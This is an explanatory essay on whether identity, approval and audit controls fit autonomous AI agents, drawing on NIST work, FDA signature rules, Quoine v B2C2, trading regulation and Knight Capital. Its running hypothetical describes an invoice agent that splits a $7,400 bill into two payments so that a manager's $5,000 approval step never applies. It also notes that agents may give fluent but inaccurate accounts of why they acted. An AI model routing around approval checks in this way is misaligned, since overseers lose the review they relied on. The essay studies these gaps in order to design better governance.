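# Do identity, approval and audit controls fit autonomous AI agents?

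## What do identity, approval and audit controls assume about whoever is acting?

Identity, approval and audit controls are the rules and software settings organisations use to govern what happens in their systems, accounts and records. Identity controls, such as logins, determine who may act. Approval controls, such as a manager's sign-off, determine who must agree before an action takes effect. Audit controls, such as activity logs, record what happened and who did it so that someone else can check later, usually after something has gone wrong.

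For decades, the user of a login was either an employee or a program following steps its programmer had specified. Organisations now also give logins to AI agents, which are software built on a generative AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Whether identity, approval and audit controls still work for agents depends on what their designers assumed about employees. Some of these assumptions are explicit in the standards, but many went unstated because nobody had a reason to state them when the user was human.

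### One company's payments

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a "principal" access to certain information. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants permissions and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". This definition combines two roles, holding a permission and answering for its use. A human employee almost always has both, so the distinction is easy to miss.

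At a hypothetical company, a clerk enters supplier invoices into the accounts system, and a manager must approve any payment above $5,000. Every month, an auditor who reports to neither of them checks a sample of the log against the paperwork.

The clerk logs in with a password and a code from her phone. Together these are her credential, the secret, key or token that a system uses to recognise who or what is asking. Checking the credential is called authentication, and deciding what she may then do is called authorisation. The company decides this by role, so every accounts clerk can enter invoices and read supplier records, but none can change a supplier's bank details. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats a role as a job function, and whoever holds the job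 inherits its permissions. It also includes the rule of least privilege, under which an actor gets only the access its task needs. Organisations are supposed to review this access at intervals and withdraw any that is no longer justified.

The manager's approval serves separation of duties, the rule that no single actor may both start and approve a sensitive act. In NIST's catalogue, this rule is meant to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion. A dishonest clerk cannot push a large payment through alone, but could do so with a dishonest manager's help. For especially sensitive commands, NIST offers dual authorisation, which requires two authorised individuals to approve a command before it runs, and suggests rotating that duty among staff to make collusion harder.

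The auditor works from the audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what. The catalogue requires each audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the individuals or objects involved. It does not require the reason for the action. The company has non-repudiation if the evidence is strong enough that the clerk cannot credibly deny an entry. It might obtain this through digital signatures.

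### From a login to someone who answers

Suppose the auditor's sample includes two payments to the same packaging supplier on the same afternoon, one of $4,600 and one of $2,800. Each is under the limit, but a single payment of the $7,400 total would have gone to the manager for approval.

The log entries carry the clerk's account name, and only the clerk knows the password and holds the phone, so the auditor concludes that the clerk made them. She knows the $5,000 rule and made two entries where one would have done, so the auditor infers that she had a reason. The supplier may have billed two orders on one invoice, or she may have wanted to avoid involving the manager. The log fits both explanations, so the auditor asks her. If she produces two purchase orders, the matter ends there. If she has no explanation, the company can retrain, discipline or dismiss her, and she knew that when she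 made the entries.

A company therefore infers from a credential who acted, then infers that this person intended the action, and so has someone it can question and punish. Any of these steps can fail even when the actor is human. People lend out passwords, managers approve things they have not read, and NIST cautions organisations about shared accounts because of the "lack of accountability" that comes with them. The controls never proved what anyone intended, but they made one explanation of events much more likely than the others and gave the auditor a person to question.

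For that to work, five things have to be roughly true of whoever is acting:

1. One credential means one actor. If three clerks share a login, the auditor learns that one of them made the payments and no more.
2. The role predicts the acts. The company can write the clerk's permissions in advance because it knows what clerks do all day. Monitoring leans on the same idea. NIST's control for atypical account use looks for access at times or from places that do not match an individual's normal pattern, which presupposes that the individual has one.
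3. The approver understands the act and has time to look at it. Saltzer and Schroeder had a word, "prescript", for a rule that people must follow before they get access, and its point was to introduce "an opportunity for human judgment" about whether they need it. An opportunity is all it is. The manager still has to use it.
4. The actor can later say why. Audit records could do without a field for reasons because the clerk carried the reasons in her head, and in the folder on her desk.
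5. Sanctions deter. Before granting access, US government systems display a notice that unauthorised use is subject to criminal and civil penalties. NIST's catalogue calls for the notice only where human users log in. Where there is no human interface, there is nobody to warn.

### A rule that requires a person

In one field, American law states nearly all of this explicitly. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a 1997 rule of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets the conditions under which the agency treats electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper records and handwritten signatures. It covers, among other things, the records that drug makers must keep or submit. The current text is in *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) on eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

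Each electronic signature must be "unique to one individual", and the organisation may never reuse it or reassign it to anyone else. The organisation must verify the individual's identity before assigning the signature. A non-biometric signature needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, and the organisation must administer it so that anyone else trying to use it would need at least one collaborator. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Written policies must hold individuals accountable for what they initiate under their signatures, "in order to deter record and signature falsification".

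The rules cover credentials, the person, intention and sanctions within a few pages. Intention is part of even the definitions, since an electronic signature is the binding equivalent of the individual's handwritten one, and a handwritten signature counts only if the signer makes it "with the present intention to authenticate a writing".

On a plain reading, an AI agent cannot sign under Part 11. The rule's definitions do not include "individual", but the rule treats an individual as having a handwritten signature and an identity to verify, which describes a human being. An employee who lent an agent her signature would break the requirement that signatures be used only by their genuine owners. The rule does not obviously prohibit an agent from drafting a record that a person then signs. It is less clear whether "review" or "authorship" beside that person's name would still mean what the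 FDA intended in 1997, and the rule gives little guidance on this.

The invoice company doesn't make drugs, so these rules don't apply to it. Its controls depend on the same tie to a person, but only by habit and policy.

### What an agent does

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model with a program around it that supplies the model's input and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a NIST project on agent identity, describes a system that takes in instructions, uses them to acquire further context from other resources, processes the results, may take some action, and returns a response. The paper stresses that this is a loop in which the agent may fetch tools and resources for the model many times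 before it finishes. It leaves out systems in which a model answers purely from its training data or only looks up documents before answering.

Suppose such an agent takes over the clerk's job, with instructions to enter the day's supplier invoices, match each one to its purchase order and pay those that match. The surrounding program gives the model these instructions, the first invoice and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters, such as a search of the purchase orders for a particular supplier and an amount of $7,400. The program runs the search and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces the next call, and the cycle repeats. Nobody decides beforehand how many cycles there will be or which tools the model will use.

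The search finds no order for $7,400. An older invoice program would have been deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, as its programmer specified. It would have reached a line such as "no match: send to a person", which anyone could have found by reading the code. The agent's model instead selects the warehouse delivery records, then a list of every open order with that supplier. It then writes a short script that tries combinations of open orders until some add up to the invoice. The script finds two, for $4,600 and $2,800, and the agent posts one payment against each. Both payments are under $5,000, so the manager doesn't see them.

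"Novel logic" in an agent means that the script did not exist that morning, no one at the company or the AI developer wrote or read it, and the agent might treat the same invoice differently tomorrow. The reconciliation may well be correct, but the payments have bypassed the approval rule, and the log holds the same two lines that the human clerk would have left.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) gives the example of a support agent whose model selects the email tool and composes the recipient, subject and body. That action, with those parameters, did not exist until the model composed it, so no policy author could have listed it. The parameters are the problem because, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, a rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not specify which payments it may make.

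### Where the assumptions give

The assumption that each actor has its own credential already often fails in practice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that let one program call another. The rest let them use human credentials. The paper takes these figures from another publication, so they are only a rough guide. Oswal and Cadeddu note that if the company's agent logs in as the clerk, no downstream log can distinguish its actions from hers. An agent may also split its task and start subordinate agents that work in parallel, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) considers a new problem in the management of human or service accounts.

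Roles are little better for predicting what an agent will do, because the agent finds out which access it needs while it works. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner account from consumer finance, describes access reviews that found permissions with no role justification, because the role model had assumed an employee with defined duties. Such a finding counts against the institution in an audit even if no attack has occurred.

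*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that human approvers may tire and rubber-stamp requests when they have to authorise large numbers of actions they did not initiate. Giving the review to a second agent is a weak fix, because agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and may fall for the same hostile inputs. If the company replaced the manager with a copy of the clerk's agent, the two roles would still be separate on the organisation chart, but there would be little independent review.

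The auditor can also ask the agent why it made the two payments and will get a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe what actually produced them. Rerunning the afternoon may not help either. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop observed that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents difficult to reproduce.

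Sanctions are the simplest case, and they assume that whoever is acting has something to lose. An agent has no job, savings or reputation, so deterrence has to work on the people around it, and someone must first determine which people those are. This was easier with human employees, because the auditor at least knew whom to question first. *Who Governs the Machine?* goes further, calling it straightforward because the chain from human decision to system action was direct, auditable and complete. That overstates the contrast, since employees also borrowed passwords and approved requests without reading them.

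### Adapt the controls, or replace them

One response is that agents are a new kind of account holder, which organisations already know how to manage. They would give each agent its own identity, tie it to the person who launched it, keep its permissions narrow and brief, and log what it does. NIST takes roughly this view. In an August 2026 post quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, it calls today's identity standards and practices the foundation for future agent protocols. It also warns that shared credentials, static tokens, overly broad access and too many human approvals would bring back vulnerabilities that specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. Sharing API keys was bad practice long before agents, so a fair amount of the apparent failure may come from not applying the controls.

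Vatsal Gupta, an identity specialist writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, argues that existing access protocols assume predictable application behaviour and a single authenticated principal, and that agents violate both assumptions. He still thinks organisations can extend the framework of least privilege, segregation of duties and auditable access reviews to agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST published ten design tenets in October 2026 and acknowledged that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every one.

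The other response, put most directly in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), is that better identification for the agent answers the wrong question. Under this proposal, a consequential action depends on whether independent parties have established its real-world preconditions. Permission to use a particular tool doesn't establish them. In the invoice example, a payment would go out only once the warehouse had confirmed delivery, purchasing had confirmed the order and a fixed rule had checked the amount, whether a clerk, an agent or a script had asked for it. The proposal is less of a break than "replace" suggests, since it is modelled on how human institutions already demand evidence at the point of action, and its technical parts are well established. The hardest choice is still open, since the proposal doesn't settle which actions deserve this treatment or what evidence should suffice.

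Oswal and Cadeddu take a middle position. They hold that each existing mechanism is correct for the principal it was designed for, but that agents need a further layer that decides on every action before it takes effect. They work for a company that is building such a layer, and they say they have no measured outcomes to report. They consider simple checks inside the agent's own process enough if its possible actions are few, fixed and known in advance, it operates within a single trust domain with no outside counterparties, and no third party will ever need convincing of what it did. An invoice agent that could only match or escalate would probably meet the first condition, but the one that writes scripts does not.

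NIST's concept paper on agent identity drew about 650 emailed responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said the community is split over whether standards should be evolutionary or revolutionary, with the evolutionary camp the larger, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. This gives some indication of where practitioners stand but is only weak evidence of who is right. NIST had asked how to apply existing standards to agents, a question more likely to attract people who think it can be done. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that the new identity and accountability frameworks were at too early a stage to tell whether they would be effective or practical at scale.

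How hard it is to adapt the controls to agents depends on why they worked before. The company could add a rule that totals each supplier's payments over a day and sends anything above $5,000 to the manager. That rule would have caught the split invoice whoever posted it, and if most of the protection came from limits like this, adapting the controls is largely a matter of engineering. But the clerk's expectation that somebody might ask her about the invoice was also a control, and giving the agent a new credential would not replace it.

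## Why was automation treated as an extension of human intent?

Companies let software post payments, reorder stock and trade shares long before anyone built agents, and auditors still had someone to question when software replaced the clerk. If the older invoice program paid something it shouldn't have, the auditor could find the line of code responsible and ask the programmer what it was for. Engineers and judges mostly regarded a program as a way for its makers or owners to act in advance. The controls relied on this unstated view, which is much older than they are.

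### The engine, the surprise and the checkers program

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To head off exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her claim was about where the engine's results come from, and she did not say that people would foresee them all. She expected that recasting known formulas for the engine would throw new light on them.

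In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing called this remark "Lady Lovelace's objection". He answered that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", usually because he had guessed at a result instead of working it out. He thought the objection assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. His answer doesn't refute Lovelace's own claim, because a result can surprise people and still follow strictly from what they put in. Later in the paper he went further and predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

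By 1960 such machines existed. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. This belief reassured people that they could step in and change a machine's course at any time.

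Wiener's counterexample was a family of checkers programs from IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives fixed weights to things like pieces won and mobility, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops now and then to review past games and calculate which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could play markedly better than the person who had written it.

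He granted that people could probably come to understand any machine they built eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late to do anything. Learning programs deprive the designer and the operator of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions, so they may be able to intervene but lack the information to know that they should.

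Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Wiener had retold fairy tales about genies who grant wishes literally. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Samuel denies that a machine is a genie or has a will. He restates the belief Wiener had attacked, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring an occasional malfunction. He says any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He does not seem to have softened his view later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he praised an early paper of Wiener's as level-headed but regretted his "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

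I think the two men mostly agreed about what the program did but disagreed about whose doing it was. Samuel's answer depends on the subsidiary intentions. The programmer chooses the factors that the program weighs and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but the weights themselves come from the games. Calling the weights the programmer's intention is reasonable when there are few of them and each belongs to a factor he named. It becomes less informative as more steps separate his choices from the program's behavior. A language model's developer also specifies a learning procedure, so by Samuel's rule, the script that the invoice agent wrote to match one bill to two orders would express a subsidiary intention of engineers who had never heard of the packaging supplier.

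### Courts and the absent human

Courts had to decide the narrower question of who bears the result when no human takes part in a transaction. They usually answered it by finding an earlier human act.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's ruling in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), on contracts that trading programs made with each other, draws on two English cases. One is *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), in which Lord Denning considered a customer who puts money into an automatic machine and gets a ticket, with nobody at the other end to agree. He held that the proprietor makes the offer beforehand, by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts it by paying.

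The other case, from 2007, involved insurance software from Software Solutions Partners. After a broker typed in a customer's details, the software used criteria the insurers had agreed in advance to calculate quotes and check the risk, then generated the policy without referring the risk to the insurers. The High Court held that insurers were bound by policies they did not yet know about, because they had set the criteria and invited brokers to use the software.

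*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit in 1972, concerned a Kansas driver who had let his car insurance lapse. At 12:45 a.m. on 4 October 1969, he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. Without either fact, State Farm's computer issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m., 44 minutes before the accident.

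State Farm argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse cover, because a computer's "unyielding and unimaginative processes" had produced the notice. The judges rejected this argument. They wrote that "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault", since a computer can work only with what "its human programmers" give it.

Samuel could have written that, though the judges cited no computer scientist and were probably just stating common sense. The remark also mattered less to the decision than its fame might suggest. Under Kansas law, the question was whether State Farm had intentionally given up a right it knew it had. The claims staff had heard about the accident by 6 October, four days before the notice went out, and the judges treated their knowledge as the company's. They inferred the intention from the issuing of the policy. The court thus pieced together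 the company's intention from several people's knowledge and a computer's output. No programmer had meant to insure a man for an accident that had already happened, and the claims staff who knew about it doubted that he was covered.

### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore case is harder because it turned on what somebody knew.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, continually posting buying and selling prices so that others had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program set those prices using data from other exchanges. B2C2, an English firm, traded there through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software ran the 20 best orders on the exchange through a chain of pricing strategies, which would fail if there were no orders to read. Boonen therefore gave it a standby "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for one unit of Ethereum.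 The market rate was around 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching change to the Quoter Program, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped posting new orders. A setting that would have raised an alert was off. The old orders ran down over six days. The exchange's software assessed whether customers could repay their loans partly by looking at the remaining orders, and on the night of 19 April there were so few that it classed two customers who had borrowed Ethereum as in default. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price on offer, which by then was B2C2's deep price.

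B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 Ethereum, at about 250 times the market rate. The majority counted 13 trades, while the dissenting judge referred to seven. One of the two customers on the other side owned roughly 13.5 bitcoin, and the exchange sold some 3,000 on its behalf. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms said that a filled order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

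Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, lets a court set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. Both rules required the court to decide what B2C2 knew or ought to have known while nobody at the company was watching.

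In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court thought that when a robot or trading software acts, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's at the time of writing the program. With a kitchen blender, by contrast, it is the knowledge of whoever put the ingredients in and caused it to work. He confined this approach to cases where "acts of deterministic computer programs are in issue". He expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Daley (2019), a lawyer commenting soon after the ruling, thought the judge had sensibly avoided laying down precise principles while AI was still developing.

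Four of the five appeal judges agreed with him on the contract claim. Starting from the insurance case, they reasoned that the trades were contracts even though neither side knew beforehand that there would be a trade, or at what price. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor that night and to ask what each would have known. The majority called this wholly artificial, because the parties had chosen to deal through programs and to abide by what the programs did, at least within "the ambit of their programmed parameters". The programs were deterministic, so they could do only what their programmers had set them to do, and the parties had no direct involvement in the individual trades. The judges therefore looked for knowledge by working back from the programs' output to the programmer's state of mind.

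The difficulty is that Boonen chose the deep price well before Quoine's oversight. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two legal scholars whom the judges quoted, thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as having known about a mistake that had not yet happened. They also saw that if automated traders were instead treated as knowing nothing, the doctrine of mistake would not apply to any firm that uses an algorithm.

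The majority had two answers. First, a court should look for knowledge of a type of mistake, since programmers "are not expected to be prophets". It should ask whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. Second, the court should consider what the programmer and "the person running the algorithm" knew at any time from the programming until the contract was made. A programmer who learns of the mistake while the program is running, and lets it continue so that he can profit, cannot rely on not having known when he wrote it.

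Boonen passed this test. He had cut the deep price twice, from a very high figure to 50 and then to 10, for reasons the trial judge accepted as legitimate. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price unlikely, had not considered customers trading on borrowed funds, and knew nothing about the failed Quoter Program. The next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which the majority thought inconsistent with having planned for one. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about any term of the trades. That alone might have defeated the common-law defence, so not every part of the result depended on Boonen's state of mind.

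Jonathan Mance, dissenting, drew the opposite lesson from the email. B2C2 knew that something had gone badly wrong as soon as a human looked at the trades. He agreed that the common-law rule did not fit, but would have given relief in equity. He objected that the programmer test would let Quoine win only if Boonen had somehow foreseen that night's events, or had believed that every trade that could ever happen at the deep price must be a mistake. Human traders judge an odd price against the state of the market, which the programmer test leaves out. Mance would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded in the actual circumstances. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. The majority replied that the parties had never bargained for a last look at their trades.

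### The same trades with a language model

Suppose B2C2 replaces Boonen's pricing chain with an agent. An employee instructs it to quote buying and selling prices on the exchange at all times, earn a margin and protect the firm from losses. Quoine makes the same error, the orders run out, and the agent offers Ethereum at 10 bitcoin.

If B2C2 had traded through an agent running on a bought-in model, it would still have its contracts, or at least a good argument for them under the older reasoning, because it held the agent out as ready to trade. But a court could no longer infer what somebody knew when the price was set, because nobody typed in the figure 10. Boonen was both the programmer and a director of the firm that stood to gain, whereas with a bought-in model different people hold those roles. The engineers who trained the model may never have thought about this exchange, and their beliefs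 about its buyers have little to do with whether B2C2 behaved badly.

The employee who wrote the instruction is a better candidate, and the majority's phrase about the person running the algorithm could include her. If she told the agent to look for other traders' errors, or saw the orders run out and left it running to profit, the test works about as well for her as it would have for Boonen. If she wrote only the instruction above, the court has to ask whether she knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept 10 bitcoin, even though she had no such offer in mind. The answer would be no for almost any price the agent posted.

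A court could find that she had constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable person in her position would have known. Evidence that traders generally understood that agents post wild prices into empty markets might be enough to show this. But equity also requires unconscionable conduct, which in Singapore depends on what the party actually knew, so carelessly giving a vague instruction would not meet that requirement.

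The approach from the State Farm case, which attributes to a company what any part of it knows, helps if someone in the risk department saw the orders disappear, but not if only the agent was reading them that night. The model may also have generated text, before posting the price, saying that only a buyer in error would pay it. If Boonen had written that in his notebook, B2C2 would probably have lost. It is unclear whether it should count against the firm when a model wrote it. The trial judge's remark about a computer with a mind of its own suggests he anticipated this kind of question and left it open.

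Applied unchanged to agents, the majority's test favours firms that give vague instructions. The less a firm's people specify, the less they know, and the harder it is for the other side to prove what they knew. Low and Mik worried about this immunity. Mance's test avoids it because it depends on how a reasonable trader would see a price 250 times too high, not on what a programmer knew. The drawback is less certainty, since more automated trades could be disputed afterwards.

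The firm that deploys an agent can fill part of the gap, whatever the present rules on attributing the agent's acts turn out to require. B2C2 could put a limit in ordinary code outside the model, rejecting any offer above, say, twice the last reliable market price. A person would again have chosen a parameter, and a court could ask that person why. If there were no limit, a court could ask about that too. These questions are worth asking, but they concern whether the firm took care in setting up the agent, while Quoine was about what someone had in mind when he set a price.

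### What "deterministic" leaves out

The judgments relied heavily on the programs being deterministic. The Singapore Court of Appeal defined such a program as one that always produces the same output from the same input. It then restated this, "to put it another way", as software that does just what it was programmed to do and cannot develop its own responses, which adds a second property. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on what the case means for AI, does much the same when it describes deterministic algorithms as applying pre-programmed rules to reach pre-set conclusions.

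At least three things hide behind the word "unpredictable", and they come apart easily.

**Random variation between runs.** A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Given the same list of orders, the agent might offer Ethereum at 10 bitcoin tonight and at 0.05 tomorrow. An operator can remove most of this variation by having the software always choose the most likely piece. Randomness alone is little evidence of what the author intended, since a lottery program gives a different answer every time and does exactly what its author wanted.

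Boonen's software was deterministic and he had set the number himself, yet he did not foresee the trades. Turing also wrote that machines often surprised him.

With **behaviour nobody specified**, no person wrote the rule or number that produced the act. This was only partly true of the learned weights in the checkers program, because a person had chosen what the weights applied to. It is almost entirely true of the agent's price.

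If the pricing agent's randomness were switched off and it really did give the same output for the same input, it would meet the court's definition, but there would still be no programmer who chose 10. Inferring a programmer's state of mind from an output depends on somebody having specified that output, or a rule leading to it, and not on repeatability. Read literally, the trial judge's limit to "deterministic" programs would include a language model with its randomness switched off, which can hardly be what he meant.

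The distinction matters for the company with the invoice agent because the remedies differ. Making the agent's output repeatable would help an auditor reproduce what it did on the afternoon of the split payment. Testing it on a few thousand old invoices would let the company foresee some of the behaviour it hadn't foreseen, but with either remedy the script would still have no human author.

### Was it ever true?

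One could reply that the programmer's intention was always partly a fiction, and that agents have only made the fiction harder to maintain. A passage in Creative Computing (1977), an anthology from a computing magazine, called it wrong to suppose that a programmer can accurately predict what his program will do. Nobody at Quoine intended a password change to end in forced purchases at 250 times the market price. Other trading firms have lost large sums to programs that followed their code exactly. In the State Farm case, the court found an intention that no individual held. On this view, courts decided who should bear the loss and described the decision in terms of intent, and they can continue to do so.

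This seems right on the question of who bears the result. The ticket machine, the insurance software and the reinstated policy all lead to the same result without anyone examining what a programmer intended. Fu notes in *Algorithmic Contracts* that traditional contract law presumes an agreement between two people, and programs far simpler than a language model had already strained that presumption.

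Treating automation as an extension of human intent is less convincing where the outcome depends on what somebody knew or meant, as in cases of mistake or fraud, or when an auditor is deciding whether to be suspicious. The fictional part was foresight. Boonen had almost none, and the majority said he didn't need it. But he could tell the court how and why he chose his number, and the judges could test his account against the earlier versions and the email. The author of the old invoice program could do the same for the line that sent unmatched bills to a person. Whoever set up the invoice agent can explain the instruction to pay invoices that match, but that instruction doesn't cover splitting them.

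## How were these controls adapted to earlier software that acted alone?

The older invoice program also needed access to the accounts system, so the company would have given it a service account, which is a login for a program. Companies have run payroll jobs, backups and overnight transfers this way for decades. Someone in finance is the recorded owner of the account, periodically confirms that the program still needs its access, and answers the auditor's questions. The program's code is under change control, which means one developer writes a change, another reviews it and a manager approves its release.

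None of these people looks at individual payments. The manager has agreed to a rule for paying invoices, and the program applies it whenever an invoice arrives. This worked well for most office software because a deterministic program treats like invoices alike. An auditor could test the program with one invoice of each kind, confirm that nobody had changed the code since, and learn about as much as she would from sampling thousands of payments. The same test would show almost nothing about a clerk, who might have been tired on other days and made mistakes.

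Software robots, which do clerical work by operating the same screens as an employee, required a small change to these controls. A robot reads the invoice number in one window and types it into another, following steps that someone set out beforehand. Its keystrokes look like the clerk's, so it also needs its own login.

The weak point of this approach is that owners leave. A working script attracts no attention, so a service account can keep its access for years after its recorded owner has changed jobs, when only a spreadsheet entry still ties it to a person.

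### Three rules for trading programs

Trading firms had a harder problem, because their programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them and a bad order can cost other people money. Regulators therefore had to specify what should replace a person's approval.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adapted these controls to trading software in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. A broker must have automatic controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the customer or the firm. The controls must also stop orders that look like mistakes because their price or size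 is out of range or they seem to duplicate earlier orders. The broker must apply the price and size limits to single orders or to orders over a short period, so a program cannot evade them by sending many small orders.

These limits apply to an order whether a trader or a program composed it. People are responsible for the controls themselves. The firm must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

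The second American rule, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, applies to the people who develop trading software. In 2015 FINRA described trading algorithms as systems that initiate "pre-programmed trading instructions based on specified variables", and noted that an employee doing the same trading by hand would have had to register first. Since January 2017, under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016), anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm has had to pass an exam and register as a Securities Trader. So has anyone who supervises that work from day to day. A head trader who devises the strategy and a lead developer who oversees the coding must both register, while a junior developer on the team presumably does not have to. FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one person who understands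 both the strategy and its code well enough to judge whether the result is lawful.

A firm that buys an off-the-shelf algorithm has no designer to register, but the employee who monitors the algorithm's performance must still be registered as a Securities Trader. The firm is responsible for what the algorithm does.

European law went furthest in letting records name an algorithm instead of a person. Investment firms report their transactions to regulators, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) requires each report to identify the person or computer algorithm that made the investment decision. The stated reason is that either "may be responsible for market abuse". If several people made the decision together, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. The United Kingdom kept the rule after leaving the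 EU. *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, requires an algorithm's designation to be unique to each set of code or trading strategy, used consistently, and unique over time.

A report can therefore show no human decision-maker, but a companion regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires records that let investigators trace a trade to a person. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update of the software. For every material change, the firm records when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The firm must also be able to match any order to the algorithm that sent it and to the responsible trader, desk or client. An investigator can then trace a suspicious trade to the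 code and use the change record to find who made and approved the change. The EU has since extended the requirement to record which person or algorithm made a decision to firms that trade crypto-assets, as Springlex's *RTS on record keeping* (2025) shows.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs lost more than $460 million. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

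The program was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. Knight had written new code for it so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router and did not retest Power Peg.

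The rollout began on 27 July. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not have a second technician check the work, and no written procedure required it.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending small orders with no counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router.

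Staff tried to find the fault while the router kept running. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and an obligation to deliver about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

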